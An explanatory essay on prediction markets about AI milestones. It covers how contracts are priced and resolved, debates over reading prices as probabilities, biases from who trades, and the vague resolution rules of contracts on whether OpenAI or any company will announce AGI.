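# Resolution ambiguity and participant skew in prediction markets on AI milestones

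## How a prediction market on AI works, from price to payout

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A $1 contract trades between zero and a dollar while the outcome is still open. Newspapers and traders commonly read the price as the probability of the event, so a contract that costs 14 cents is reported as a 14% chance. Elections and sport have long been the main subjects. By early 2024 there were also contracts on artificial intelligence, such as whether a company would release a model by some date or whether it would say that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person.

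### One contract, from listing to payout

On 28 October 2025 the exchange Polymarket opened trading in a contract about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Polymarket decides which questions to list. According to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025), users can propose a question by suggesting a title, a resolution source (the publication or body whose statements will count as evidence) and some sign that people would trade it.

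A contract pays out according to its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the event, rather than its title. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* pays "Yes" if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026, Eastern Time, that OpenAI has created an AGI, and "No" otherwise. The main resolution source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. This is an announcement contract because the payout depends on what OpenAI announces, regardless of what its system can do.

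Traders set the price on Polymarket through their open offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks), which the site lists in an order book. If the best bid for "Yes" is 13 cents and the best ask is 15, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 14%, although anyone trading immediately would buy at 15 cents or sell at 13. If the gap between bid and ask is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be old. The displayed number can therefore be a price at which nobody has traded, or one at which nobody would trade now.

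In mid-May 2026 the displayed figure was 14%. At that price, one person might bid 14 cents for "Yes" and another 86 cents for "No". Because the two bids add up to a dollar, the exchange matches them, locks up the dollar and creates a "Yes" token for one buyer and a "No" token for the other. The money is in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar, and the "Yes" and "No" tokens are held on a public blockchain called Polygon. The whole dollar is locked up from the start, so the winner need not worry whether the loser can pay. Someone who already holds a "Yes" token can also sell it for 14 cents, and a "Yes" holder and a "No" holder whose asking prices add up to a dollar can hand in their tokens and split the dollar.

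The "Yes" buyer now stands to gain 86 cents on an outlay of 14, a return of 614%, or to lose the 14 cents. The "No" buyer stands to gain 14 cents on 86, about 16%. Fees reduce these returns slightly. The trader who accepts a waiting order (the taker) pays a fee, and the trader who posted it (the maker) does not. Polymarket's schedule, published in late 2026, sets the fee at C × rate × p × (1 − p), where C is the number of contracts, p is the price, and the rate for technology contracts is 0.05. A hundred "Yes" contracts at 14 cents cost $14 plus 60 cents in fees, so the buyer needs a true chance of about 14.6% to break even on average. Kalshi, the other large exchange, uses the same formula with a rate of 0.07, according to its 2022 filing, and would charge 85 cents for this trade.

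Either buyer can sell at the current price before the market ends, and many traders do only that. For those who keep their tokens, the last step is resolution, the decision that fixes the outcome and so determines who gets paid. Anyone may propose an outcome to Polymarket by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands unless somebody disputes it within two hours (this procedure is called an optimistic oracle, and a vote settles disputes that persist). Trading then stops, and each winning token is worth $1 and each losing token nothing. If 31 December 2026 passes without an announcement, the buyer who paid 86 cents for "No" collects $1, and the buyer who paid 14 cents for "Yes" gets nothing.

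### Why 14 cents is read as 14%

To someone who thinks an event has probability q, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth q dollars on average, so they have reason to buy below that price and sell above it. If the contract trades at 14 cents, people who think that is too low will buy and push the price up, and people who think it is too high will sell and push it down, until buying and selling balance. Both exchanges treat this argument as settled. Polymarket heads its explanation "Prices Are Probabilities", and Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes the price as a direct expression of market consensus.

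A balance of pressures is not obviously a probability, though, and economists have argued over what exactly it is. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a case in which the answer is clean. Give each trader a belief q and wealth y, and let each maximise expected logarithmic utility, a standard way of modelling people who mind losses more as they get poorer. At price π such a trader wants to hold

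x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, with a negative number meaning a sale. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Since every contract bought is a contract sold, these demands must add up to zero, and if wealth has nothing to do with belief that happens only when π equals the average of the q's. Three equally rich traders who believe 5%, 10% and 27% would settle on 14 cents. With $100 each, the optimist buys about 108 contracts and the two doubters sell about 75 and 33.

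If the optimist becomes twice as rich, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth and rises to about 17 cents, though nobody has learned anything. Wolfers and Zitzewitz saw a possible advantage in this weighting, since people with a record of good judgement may have grown richer by it, but whether it helps depends on where the traders' money came from.

Manski (2006) makes the sceptical case in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Suppose traders are indifferent to risk and each stakes a fixed budget whenever the price differs from their belief. A dollar buys about seven "Yes" contracts at 14 cents but barely more than one "No" contract at 86, so the two sides match only if 14% of the money is on "Yes". We can infer from the price that 14% of traders (by budget) put the chance above 14% and the rest put it below, but not how far above or below. If the doubters all think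 the event impossible and the believers think it barely likelier than the price π, the average belief is π², or about 2%. If the doubters are all just under 14% and the believers are certain, the average is 2π − π², or about 26%. A price of 14 cents is consistent with any average belief between these two.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz, answering an earlier draft, rightly called this a worst case, because it requires people to bet everything on the slightest disagreement. When they simulated traders with more ordinary caution and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, prices mostly fell within a point of the average belief. They also had real beliefs for comparison, from a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players per match gave probabilities for American football results, and prices again stayed close to the mean or median. But they warned that the fit is worst when prices are near $0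 or $1 or opinions are widely scattered. It was reliably good between 20 and 80 cents. Contracts on AGI tend to trade below that range, and opinions about AGI are very widely scattered, though traders may agree more on what OpenAI will announce before a given New Year.

A price based on traders' beliefs matches the chance of the event only if the traders are well informed and nothing else affects the price. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of markets on inflation and similar figures, lists the conditions under which price equals probability: traders indifferent to risk, shared starting beliefs, competitive trading, no fees and enough money on offer. When these conditions fail, the price also reflects fees, the gap between bid and ask, stale quotes and a premium for bearing risk. The risk premium is easy to overlook. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*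 (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether the number of sunspots will be odd or even, which has no connection with anything else a trader owns. An AGI announcement by OpenAI, however, would presumably move share prices and perhaps affect the trader's own job prospects, so some people might buy "Yes" as insurance at a price they think too high.

### Exchanges, play money and pooled forecasts

Quoted odds on AI come from several kinds of site, not all of which involve a market. Kalshi trades in US dollars, and Kalshi's *Member Agreement* describes it as a designated contract market. This means that it operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, with which it files the terms of its contracts. Its mechanics otherwise resemble Polymarket's, with an order book and a "Yes" and a "No" buyer who together put up $1. Unlike Polymarket, Kalshi allocates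 what it considers a fair payout to each side if nobody can determine whether the event happened, which matters for vague questions. A contract can therefore end somewhere between zero and a dollar.

Polymarket's main exchange matches orders on its own computers and settles them on the blockchain. Its separate American venue, Polymarket US, has a different rulebook and charges different fees, which are listed in its *Trading Fee Schedule*.

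Manifold users trade in a play-money currency called mana, and anyone can post a question. Traders lose no real money when they are wrong, but evidence from football suggests that play-money prices can still forecast well. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that two mock entrants in a football forecasting contest in the 2003 season copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and one from a play-money exchange. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. It is less clear whether this result carries over to AI, because football bettors find out every week whether they were right.

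Metaculus has no trading, so there is no price and no counterparty. Users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. A user who feels very sure cannot add weight to their forecast by staking more. An article that puts a Metaculus figure next to a Kalshi price is comparing users' combined opinion with a price set by traders' bets.

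### What makes an AI contract pay

AI questions differ most in the event that triggers payment. Five kinds cover most of them, here with an example each.

- A company's announcement: CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) has an entry for Kalshi's "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", certified on 5 January 2024.
- A product release: Kalshi (2024) filed "Will GPT-4.5 be released by <date>?" later that month, about the expected successor to OpenAI's GPT-4.
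- A leaderboard position: Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a named organisation's model ranks first, without a tie, on any daily check of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.
- A competition or benchmark result: Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* paid if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026, with two outside bodies named as verifiers.
- A named person's judgement: on Manifold the person who posts a question ordinarily resolves it, and the rules of *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a question about a prediction from the podcast *Hard Fork*, name no other judge of what counts as a claim.

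The kinds overlap, since the question in the last example also depended on a company's statement. What counts as a release can also be less clear than it sounds. The GPT-4.5 contract used OpenAI's own press releases and communications as its source, and the general template in Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* has to specify that a closed beta does not count as a release, while access for only some paying members does.

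Exchanges often list one question with several closing dates, known as a deadline ladder. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which relays Kalshi's contract, showed an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting each figure from the next gives an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027 and an 18% chance in 2028 or 2029. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that prices can be read as probabilities.

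### Scoring a probability

No single outcome can show that a price of 14 cents was wrong. The price implies that OpenAI will probably not make an announcement, but events with a 14% chance do happen. Judging accuracy requires many prices, and there are two common measures.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If prices are well calibrated, roughly one in seven contracts priced at about 14 cents will pay out. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If 30% of the events in a collection happen, a forecaster who says 30% for every event is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones are more likely.

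The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If a market gives 14% to an AGI announcement that never comes and 70% to a model release that does, the squared errors are (0.14 − 0)² = 0.0196 and (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, and their mean is 0.0548. Forecasting 50% for both would have scored 0.25. If the announcement had come, the first squared error would have been 0.7396 and the market's score about 0.41.

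Squaring the error means that forecasters do best on average by stating their honest estimate. If the true chance is p and a forecaster states f, the expected penalty is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A site that asks mostly about near-certainties will score well because its questions are easy. For AI, the bigger problem is that there are few outcomes to score. A football season yields more than 250 results, while an event such as a first announcement of AGI can happen only once.

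### How much money is involved

Technology is a small part of these markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed Polymarket's trading records from November 2022 to March 2026. After removing suspicious trades, they counted $23.67 billion paid for contracts, of which technology accounted for $260.2 million, or 1.1%. Sports accounted for 36.8%, politics 28.5% and cryptocurrency 25.2%. AI milestones are part of the technology share. These sums measure trading rather than money at stake, because a token is counted each time it changes hands.

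More recent totals come from outside firms. Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take* puts Polymarket's volume at roughly $8.9 billion for May 2026. River Markets puts Kalshi's volume at $39.7 billion for the year to February 2026, about 87% of it on sports.

Traders in AI markets bet mostly on questions that settle soon. Rocket Drew of The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, and that the odds of an AGI announcement in 2026 were 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket. The AGI contracts draw far less money. Polymarket's 2024 contract attracted $907,000 in total, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*. Trading in Polymarket's 2026 contract, which has the same wording, had reached $68,632 by mid-May 2026, more than six months after it opened. Two months later, Fortune put bets tied to the football World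 Cup final on Kalshi and Polymarket at $5.7 billion, about 80,000 times the total for the 2026 AGI contract.

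## Three views of what an AI market price is worth

A contract with only $68,632 of trading may still give a good forecast. Whether it does depends on what makes market prices accurate, and there are roughly three views on that. The exchanges and many economists credit the profit motive, which they expect to work whoever the traders are. Sceptics think it corrects prices less than the first group expects, and they have further reasons to doubt it in markets on AI milestones. The third view is to trust some contracts and disregard others. Almost all the writing behind these views is about elections, shares or sport, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation.

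### Profit corrects the price

Tarek Mansour, who runs Kalshi, defended market prices to Fortune (2024) two weeks before that year's US presidential election by saying, "People don't lie with money." This is an argument that traders are sincere, but sincere traders can be wrong, so a defence of market prices also needs some reason to think that mistaken traders affect the price less than well-informed ones.

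Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues offered such a reason in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992). They had opened a market at the University of Iowa on the 1988 presidential election. Each share in a candidate paid $2.50 multiplied by that candidate's share of the popular vote, so a price of $1.33 for George Bush meant an expected vote share of 53.2%. Only members of the university could take part, and 192 of them invested a total of $4,967. Most were male, nearly all were white, and as a group they were more Republican than the country. On the eve of the election, their prices implied that Bush would beat Michael Dukakis by 8.1 points, counting only votes for those two. He won by 7.9. The final polls of six large organisations put his lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points.

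These traders were partisan. After the third debate, 80% of the Dukakis supporters in the market thought Dukakis had done better than Bush, but only 22% of the Bush supporters agreed, and traders tended to buy shares in whoever they thought had won. Over the whole campaign, each camp bought more of its own candidate's shares than it sold. Forsythe and colleagues found that the two biases cancelling out could not explain the result, because there were too few Bush supporters among the traders, by headcount or by money.

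Their explanation is the marginal-trader hypothesis, that the price depends on a small number of active, profit-seeking traders and not on the average one. If Bush supporters bid his shares up beyond their worth, a marginal trader sells to them, buys Bush shares from Dukakis supporters who value them too low, and keeps the difference. The partisans keep their beliefs, but their enthusiasm no longer moves the price much.

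Forsythe and colleagues identified such people as traders who, on at least three days in the last three weeks, had an offer standing within two cents of the day's final price or made an offer that somebody else accepted. They found 22, all men. These traders had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for everyone else, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero. They showed no clear tendency to favour their own candidate. On 52 of the 64 days without significant news, they sold when Bush's price rose or bought when it fell.

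Other explanations could also fit these facts. Anyone who keeps offers on both sides of the price earns the gap between them, whether or not they understand politics. Forsythe et al. (1999) conceded, when they returned to the Iowa markets, that they had no direct test of the idea. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, regard Kalshi's trading records from the 2024 election as the first direct confirmation of it in a major election market.

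Marginal traders also need someone to trade against. Black (1986) pointed out in *Noise* that a person with good information should be wary of anyone willing to take the other side, since that person may know something too. If everyone reasoned this way, there would be very little trading. Markets keep going because of what Black called noise trading, in which people trade on something they mistake for information or because they enjoy it. On average, noise traders lose money to informed traders.

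Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned this into a model. One insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers, who see only everyone's combined orders, set the price at their best estimate of its value. Call their starting estimate p₀, the true value v, the variance of v Σ, the noise traders' total order u and its standard deviation σ. In equilibrium the insider orders

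x = β(v − p₀), with β = σ/√Σ,

and the market makers set

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = √Σ/(2σ).

Multiplying β by λ gives one half, so on average the price moves halfway from the starting estimate to the truth. If the market makers start at 14 cents and the insider knows that the contract is worth 24, the average price after one round is 19. If the noise doubles, the insider orders twice as much, hidden among the larger number of random orders, and each contract moves the price half as far. The average price is still 19 cents, but the insider's profit doubles. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, the price reflects all of the insider's information by the end.

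Kyle's insider gets information for free, but the economist Robin Hanson adds that people choose whether to do research, and do more when it is more profitable. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes a betting market where everyone is "invited to be paid to correct the current market price". In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that markets with more noise traders generally have more accurate prices, though he says this isn't guaranteed. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) extend the argument to people who trade to mislead others. They argue that if other traders are unsure which price a manipulator wants, the manipulator is another source of profit for informed traders.

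Black thought that more noise makes prices less accurate, although people often cite this work as if it all agreed. Informed traders take larger positions and spend more on research, he argued, but a larger position is a larger risk, and they can never be sure that they have information rather than noise. So they stop before they have removed the whole error. Kyle acknowledged that the steadiness of prices in his model would disappear if the insider disliked risk. Whether uninformed traders improve a price therefore depends on how much risk informed traders will bear and how much a correct forecast earns them. On an AGI contract with under $70,000 of trading in half a year, any winnings for informed traders have to come out of that sum, which would not pay for much research.

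Black's standard for an accurate market was also loose. Writing about shares, he called a market efficient if the price was more than half and less than twice the true value, and he thought almost all markets met that test at least 90% of the time. By that test, a 14-cent contract would be efficiently priced if its true chance of paying out were anywhere between 7% and 28%.

None of these mechanisms requires the traders to resemble the public. A poll counts each person's answer equally, so it needs a representative sample. A market gives the most weight to people who stake the most and none to people who don't trade. Crane and Strumpf express the resulting bias as the product of two dollar-weighted differences: the difference in make-up between the traders and the reference population, and the difference in belief between the groups involved. Suppose men supply 90% of the money in a market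 but are 50% of the population, and think an event is five percentage points more likely than women do. The price will then be two points higher than in a balanced market. If men and women hold the same beliefs about the event, the imbalance causes no bias.

For AI, the relevant type is probably outlook, not sex. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years seem more likely than others to trade an AGI contract, and they also differ from others on when AGI will arrive. If so, both factors in the product are nonzero, and the defence of the price has to rely on well-funded traders who can put their outlook aside.

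### Why prices on AI milestones may mislead

In Manski's model, traders stake their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. This leaves the average belief uncertain, and it also means that news changes the price only if it makes somebody switch sides. With 14% of the money on "Yes", a 14-cent price marks the 86th percentile of traders' probability estimates, weighted by budget. If all the doubters then learn something that lowers their estimates from 10% to 1%, the price stays at 14 cents because their whole budget was already on "No".

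More cautious traders would have kept some money back and could now bet more, which is why Wolfers and Zitzewitz found prices closer to the average belief. But real traders can also run out of money or prefer to keep it elsewhere. Manski observes that when traders are risk-averse, the price depends on how their beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk are related, and nobody can infer all three from the price alone.

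Defenders of markets replied that they had never claimed what Manski refuted, that the price is the traders' average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) says the claim was that the price predicts well, perhaps better than anything else, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what people know. Crane and Strumpf use the theorem to defend markets, arguing that because a price is not an average of opinions, research on when averaged crowds go wrong does not apply to it. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves a good record as the only reason to trust the price, and contracts on AGI have almost no record.

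Sceptics also object to who is trading. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied every trade in the 2012 presidential market on the Intrade exchange. They describe traders in such markets as predominantly young and male, and argue that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who are not necessarily the best informed. In their data, 87% of traders never changed the direction of their bet. Those willing to take either side, who most resemble the informed traders of economic theory, held 6% of accounts and did 15% of the trading.

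One Intrade account placed more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win, largely through standing offers near the current price, and lost almost $7 million. The Iowa study identified marginal traders by where they placed their offers, so this trader would presumably have counted as one. Setting the price evidently doesn't prove that a trader has good judgement. Rothschild and Sethi still accept that prediction markets have a strong record on elections, but call it "something of a mystery", given who trades and why.

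Better Markets, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes much further. In its fact sheet *Predictably, "Prediction Markets" Are Just Casinos*, Schiffrin (2026) argues that young men with a taste for gambling dominate these markets and have no special ability to predict anything, so the odds carry little information. Some of the evidence is weak. Schiffrin faults the markets for giving the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro's capture a low chance shortly before it happened, and for favouring the losing team in a Super Bowl, but such results would occur regularly even if the odds were accurate.

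The complaint that traders are unrepresentative also applies differently to AI markets. Voters decide elections, so it at least makes sense to ask whether traders resemble them, but no electorate decides when a company announces AGI. A sample of the general public might forecast that date less accurately than a group of young programmers. The danger is that the programmers read the same websites and make the same mistakes, and that too few well-funded traders disagree with them and bet against them.

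AI milestones raise further difficulties that elections mostly don't. One is that many of the deadlines are years away. Suppose a contract with four years to run trades at 44 cents, and a trader is convinced that the true chance is 35%. "No" costs 56 cents and, by the trader's estimate, pays 65 cents on average. That is a gain of 16%, or less than 4% a year before fees. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, this is a poor reward for correcting a nine-point error. The trader may be able to sell earlier at a profit, but only if others come to share that opinion.

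Markets are also supposed to improve through selection. Blume and Easley describe the old argument, associated with the Chicago School of economics, that accurate traders grow richer and prices come to reflect their views. It only works with many bets whose outcomes are known. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that this argument applies directly even to elections, since each is a unique event. Traders can at least build a record over hundreds of races, whereas a company announces AGI for the first time only once. Meanwhile, traders can grow rich on contracts about model releases and leaderboards, but predicting when a company will release its next model is a different skill from predicting when it will declare that it has built AGI.

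Then there is the wording. Schiffrin's best example is a contract on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela, which ended in an argument about whether an operation with 150 military aircraft that captured the country's leader was an invasion. "AGI" is a good deal vaguer than "invade". The price of a vague contract includes a forecast of the ruling as well as of the event:

price = P(clear yes) + P(unclear) × P(ruling of "Yes" if unclear).

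Suppose there is a 6% chance that a company plainly announces AGI, and a 20% chance that it says something arguable, which the people deciding the outcome would accept 40% of the time. A contract that pays $1 if AGI is announced is then worth 6 + 8 = 14 cents. Even if every trader were rational and fully informed, a newspaper that reported a 14% chance of a plain announcement would overstate that chance by more than a factor of two.

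Finally, the company can bring about the outcome itself. OpenAI can announce that it has built AGI without anyone else's approval. Schiffrin writes that only "a handful of people know the answer" to a contract on the next head of the US central bank, and the same may often be true of a laboratory's plans. Defenders of markets can reply that insiders are what make the price accurate in Kyle's model, but insiders do this by winning money from everyone else. If company rules or fear of exposure keep them out, the remaining traders are guessing at a decision that a few executives will make.

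### Trust that depends on the question

One can accept most of both arguments and conclude that a price deserves weight when the event is near, well defined and heavily traded, and little weight otherwise. Support for this view comes largely from exceptions that researchers report while defending markets.

Two studies found poor forecasts in markets with little trading. Forsythe and colleagues ran seven more election markets after 1988, and six forecast well. The exception was the market on the 1990 Illinois Senate race, which few people in Iowa wanted to trade. Crane and Strumpf report a similar exception for contracts on 24 House districts in 2024, which drew under $250,000 in total and did worse than a poll-based model. Distance and vague wording can't explain these poor forecasts, because the events were days or months away and had clear outcomes. The comparison with AI is not exact,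 since the House contracts averaged only about $10,000 each and had six days to trade, far less money and time than the AGI contract had.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices grew more accurate as closing approached. This gives only limited support to the view that distant prices deserve less trust than other distant forecasts, because any forecaster does better as more of the answer becomes public. Showing that market prices are worse would require comparing them with other forecasts made on the same date.

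Even the strongest believer in incentives can accept that clear wording matters. Traders who study AI closely can profit from what they learn, but on a vague contract part of the reward goes to whoever best predicts how the contract will be resolved. The more the payout depends on interpretation, the less reason traders have to research the technology.

On this view, the price of a contract on which company's model will lead a named leaderboard at the end of the month could deserve serious attention, while the price of a contract on AGI before 2030 would be closer to a measure of mood. Cases in between are harder to judge. A release contract may have clear rules and a close deadline but hardly any money behind it, and someone has to decide how much trading is enough. Unless supporters of this view set thresholds in advance, they risk calling a market good whenever its forecast succeeds and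 bad whenever it fails.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how to judge the price. Marginal Revolution compares it with other ways of combining information and defends it as perhaps the best predictor available. Schiffrin attacks it on whether the odds tell a reader anything worth knowing. A price of 14 cents on AGI could be the best forecast anyone has and still be too unreliable to plan around.

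The rest of the disagreement concerns facts, and each position leads to different expectations about them.

| Question | If profit corrects prices | If AI prices mislead | If trust depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the contracts measure? | Traders read the rules, so the price is a sound estimate of the event as written, whatever the headline. | Traders in vague contracts are pricing different events, and readers mistake a bet on a company's words for a forecast about technology. | Prices are informative for releases and rankings with plain criteria, and poor for AGI. |
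| Who decides the outcome? | Traders allow for the likely ruling in advance, so disputes seldom surprise the market. | Much of the price is a guess about the ruling, and prices jump when a dispute begins. | Disputes cluster in vague contracts and hardly affect the others. |
| Does a narrow set of traders bias the price? | No. The most active traders' positions do not follow their age, sex or outlook. | Yes. Traders share the same errors about AI, so prices err in the same direction across many contracts. | Bias appears where there are few active traders and fades as trading grows. |
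| Are long shots overpriced? | Only slightly, by about as much as fees and the cost of waiting allow. | Yes, and most of all when the deadline is years away. | Overpricing shrinks as the deadline approaches and more money arrives. |
| How easily can someone move the price? | A push attracts traders who profit by reversing it, so it soon fades. | A modest sum moves the price for long enough that newspapers quote it. | A push lasts in a thin market and fades quickly in a busy one. |

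## What contracts on AGI measure

Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI, and Kalshi has one on OpenAI and another on any company. The rules for these three contracts don't define AGI. All three depend on an announcement, so a buyer of "Yes" is betting that a company will make a statement and that the exchange will accept it as a claim to have built AGI.

### The rules side by side

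Each OpenAI contract has a few lines of rules. The any-company contract has longer rules, mostly about wording, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces.

| | Polymarket: OpenAI before 2027 | Kalshi: OpenAI | Kalshi: any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | OpenAI announces that it has created an AGI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | A company "officially announces" that it has achieved AGI |
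| Who may speak | OpenAI or "an official representative" | OpenAI, with no further detail | The company, with no further detail |
| Remarks in interviews | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though "officially" may exclude some |
| Required words | None | None | An explicit claim to have AGI; "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not count |
| Definition of AGI | None | None | None |
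| Evidence | Official information from OpenAI, and also a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is clearly an official representative under Polymarket's rules, but an OpenAI researcher posting on a personal account may not be, and the rules give no way to tell. Kalshi's OpenAI contract is even vaguer, since "OpenAI announces" could mean a press release, a blog post or anything Altman says in public. The word "officially" in the any-company contract suggests press releases and filings, but a chief executive on a podcast is arguably speaking for the company too.

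Polymarket's contract also relies on several sources without a rule for conflicts between them. This is partly why ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), from a site that grades the clarity of contracts, gave it a C in June. Suppose Altman makes an offhand remark, newspapers report that OpenAI has declared AGI, and the company's press office denies it. Official information would then support "No" and the consensus of reporting would support "Yes". Kalshi's OpenAI contract accepts evidence only from OpenAI, but this only partly solves the problem, because Altman's remark and the press office's denial both come from OpenAI.

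In May 2026 Polymarket also displayed a commentary next to the rules. The commentary defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has long used this definition, but the contract's rules do not include it. If OpenAI announced AGI and meant something much weaker, "Yes" would apparently still win.

Kalshi's any-company contract has strict rules about what an announcement must say but loose rules about who can make it. Any private firm's announcement can trigger a payout if at least two of the listed news organisations have covered the firm's financing or corporate profile, and nobody has to check how capable its system is. With so many eligible firms, a payout can be likely even when each firm is very unlikely to make the claim. If a hundred firms each had an independent 1% chance of declaring AGI before some date, the chance of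 at least one declaration would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. On 8 June 2026 the contract stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Those prices could reflect a belief that AI will soon match people at everything or a belief that start-ups exaggerate.

### What Altman and Huang have said

Late in 2025, after Polymarket's contract had opened, Altman told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and "okay, fine, we built AGIs". In the longer passage quoted by Windows Central, he was proposing that people stop arguing about a term nobody had defined and talk about superintelligence instead. Even so, an official representative of OpenAI had said that "we", meaning OpenAI or perhaps the whole industry, had built AGI. The remark did not settle the contract, which was still trading at 14% the following May.

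Altman was blunter in a Forbes profile, saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. Forbes printed both remarks together, and techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* relays them. If the claim had been published first and without "basically" or "very close", holders of "Yes" would have had a decent case, because none of the three contracts has rules on retractions.

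In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026), but no contract pays out on a claim that AGI is close. In July he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) describes the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, so Altman seems to have claimed more than AGI. He did not use the word "AGI", however, which is enough to disqualify the remark under the any-company rules. For the OpenAI contracts, someone would have to decide whether claiming the singularity includes claiming AGI.

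Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has been less guarded. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March 2026 how far away AGI was, he replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Huang was responding to a particular definition that Fridman had mentioned. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, gives that definition as the ability to create a $1 billion company, and Huang noted that the company would not have to last. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, observed that nobody could agree on what the term meant.

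Huang's remark is hard to apply to Kalshi's any-company contract because "we" could have meant Nvidia, the industry or humanity, and "I think" does not sound much like an official announcement. On 28 March, within days of the remark, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) showed the contract still trading, at 62% for an announcement before 2031.

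On 6 September 2026 Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang is one of the best-known executives in the industry, but on a plain reading of the rules, all three contracts should have stayed open after his post. He does not represent OpenAI, so his claim did not trigger either OpenAI contract. The any-company contract requires a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself, and Huang was crediting another company's model.

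Share prices did move, though probably not because of the word "AGI". Roytburg reports that on the next trading day CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15% and the investment group SoftBank rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He said Astra had put OpenAI back in the technical lead, and investors would have had that reason to buy even if Huang had posted nothing.

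The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better place to look for AGI than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates, so growth of 10% a year would go with real rates near 10%. Astra barely affected real rates. Halperin also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. One advantage of interest rates is that an executive can't move them far by choosing a different word. But they measure expected effects on the economy, and a system could match an educated adult at most tasks for some time before growth responded.

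### Why a company might or might not announce AGI

After Huang's September post, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He presumably does, since he sells chips for training AI. OpenAI's incentives are more mixed. Announcing AGI could attract customers and investors and would let the company claim to be first, but it would also prompt people to look for things the system can't do. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, already have a list of ten such tests, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours.

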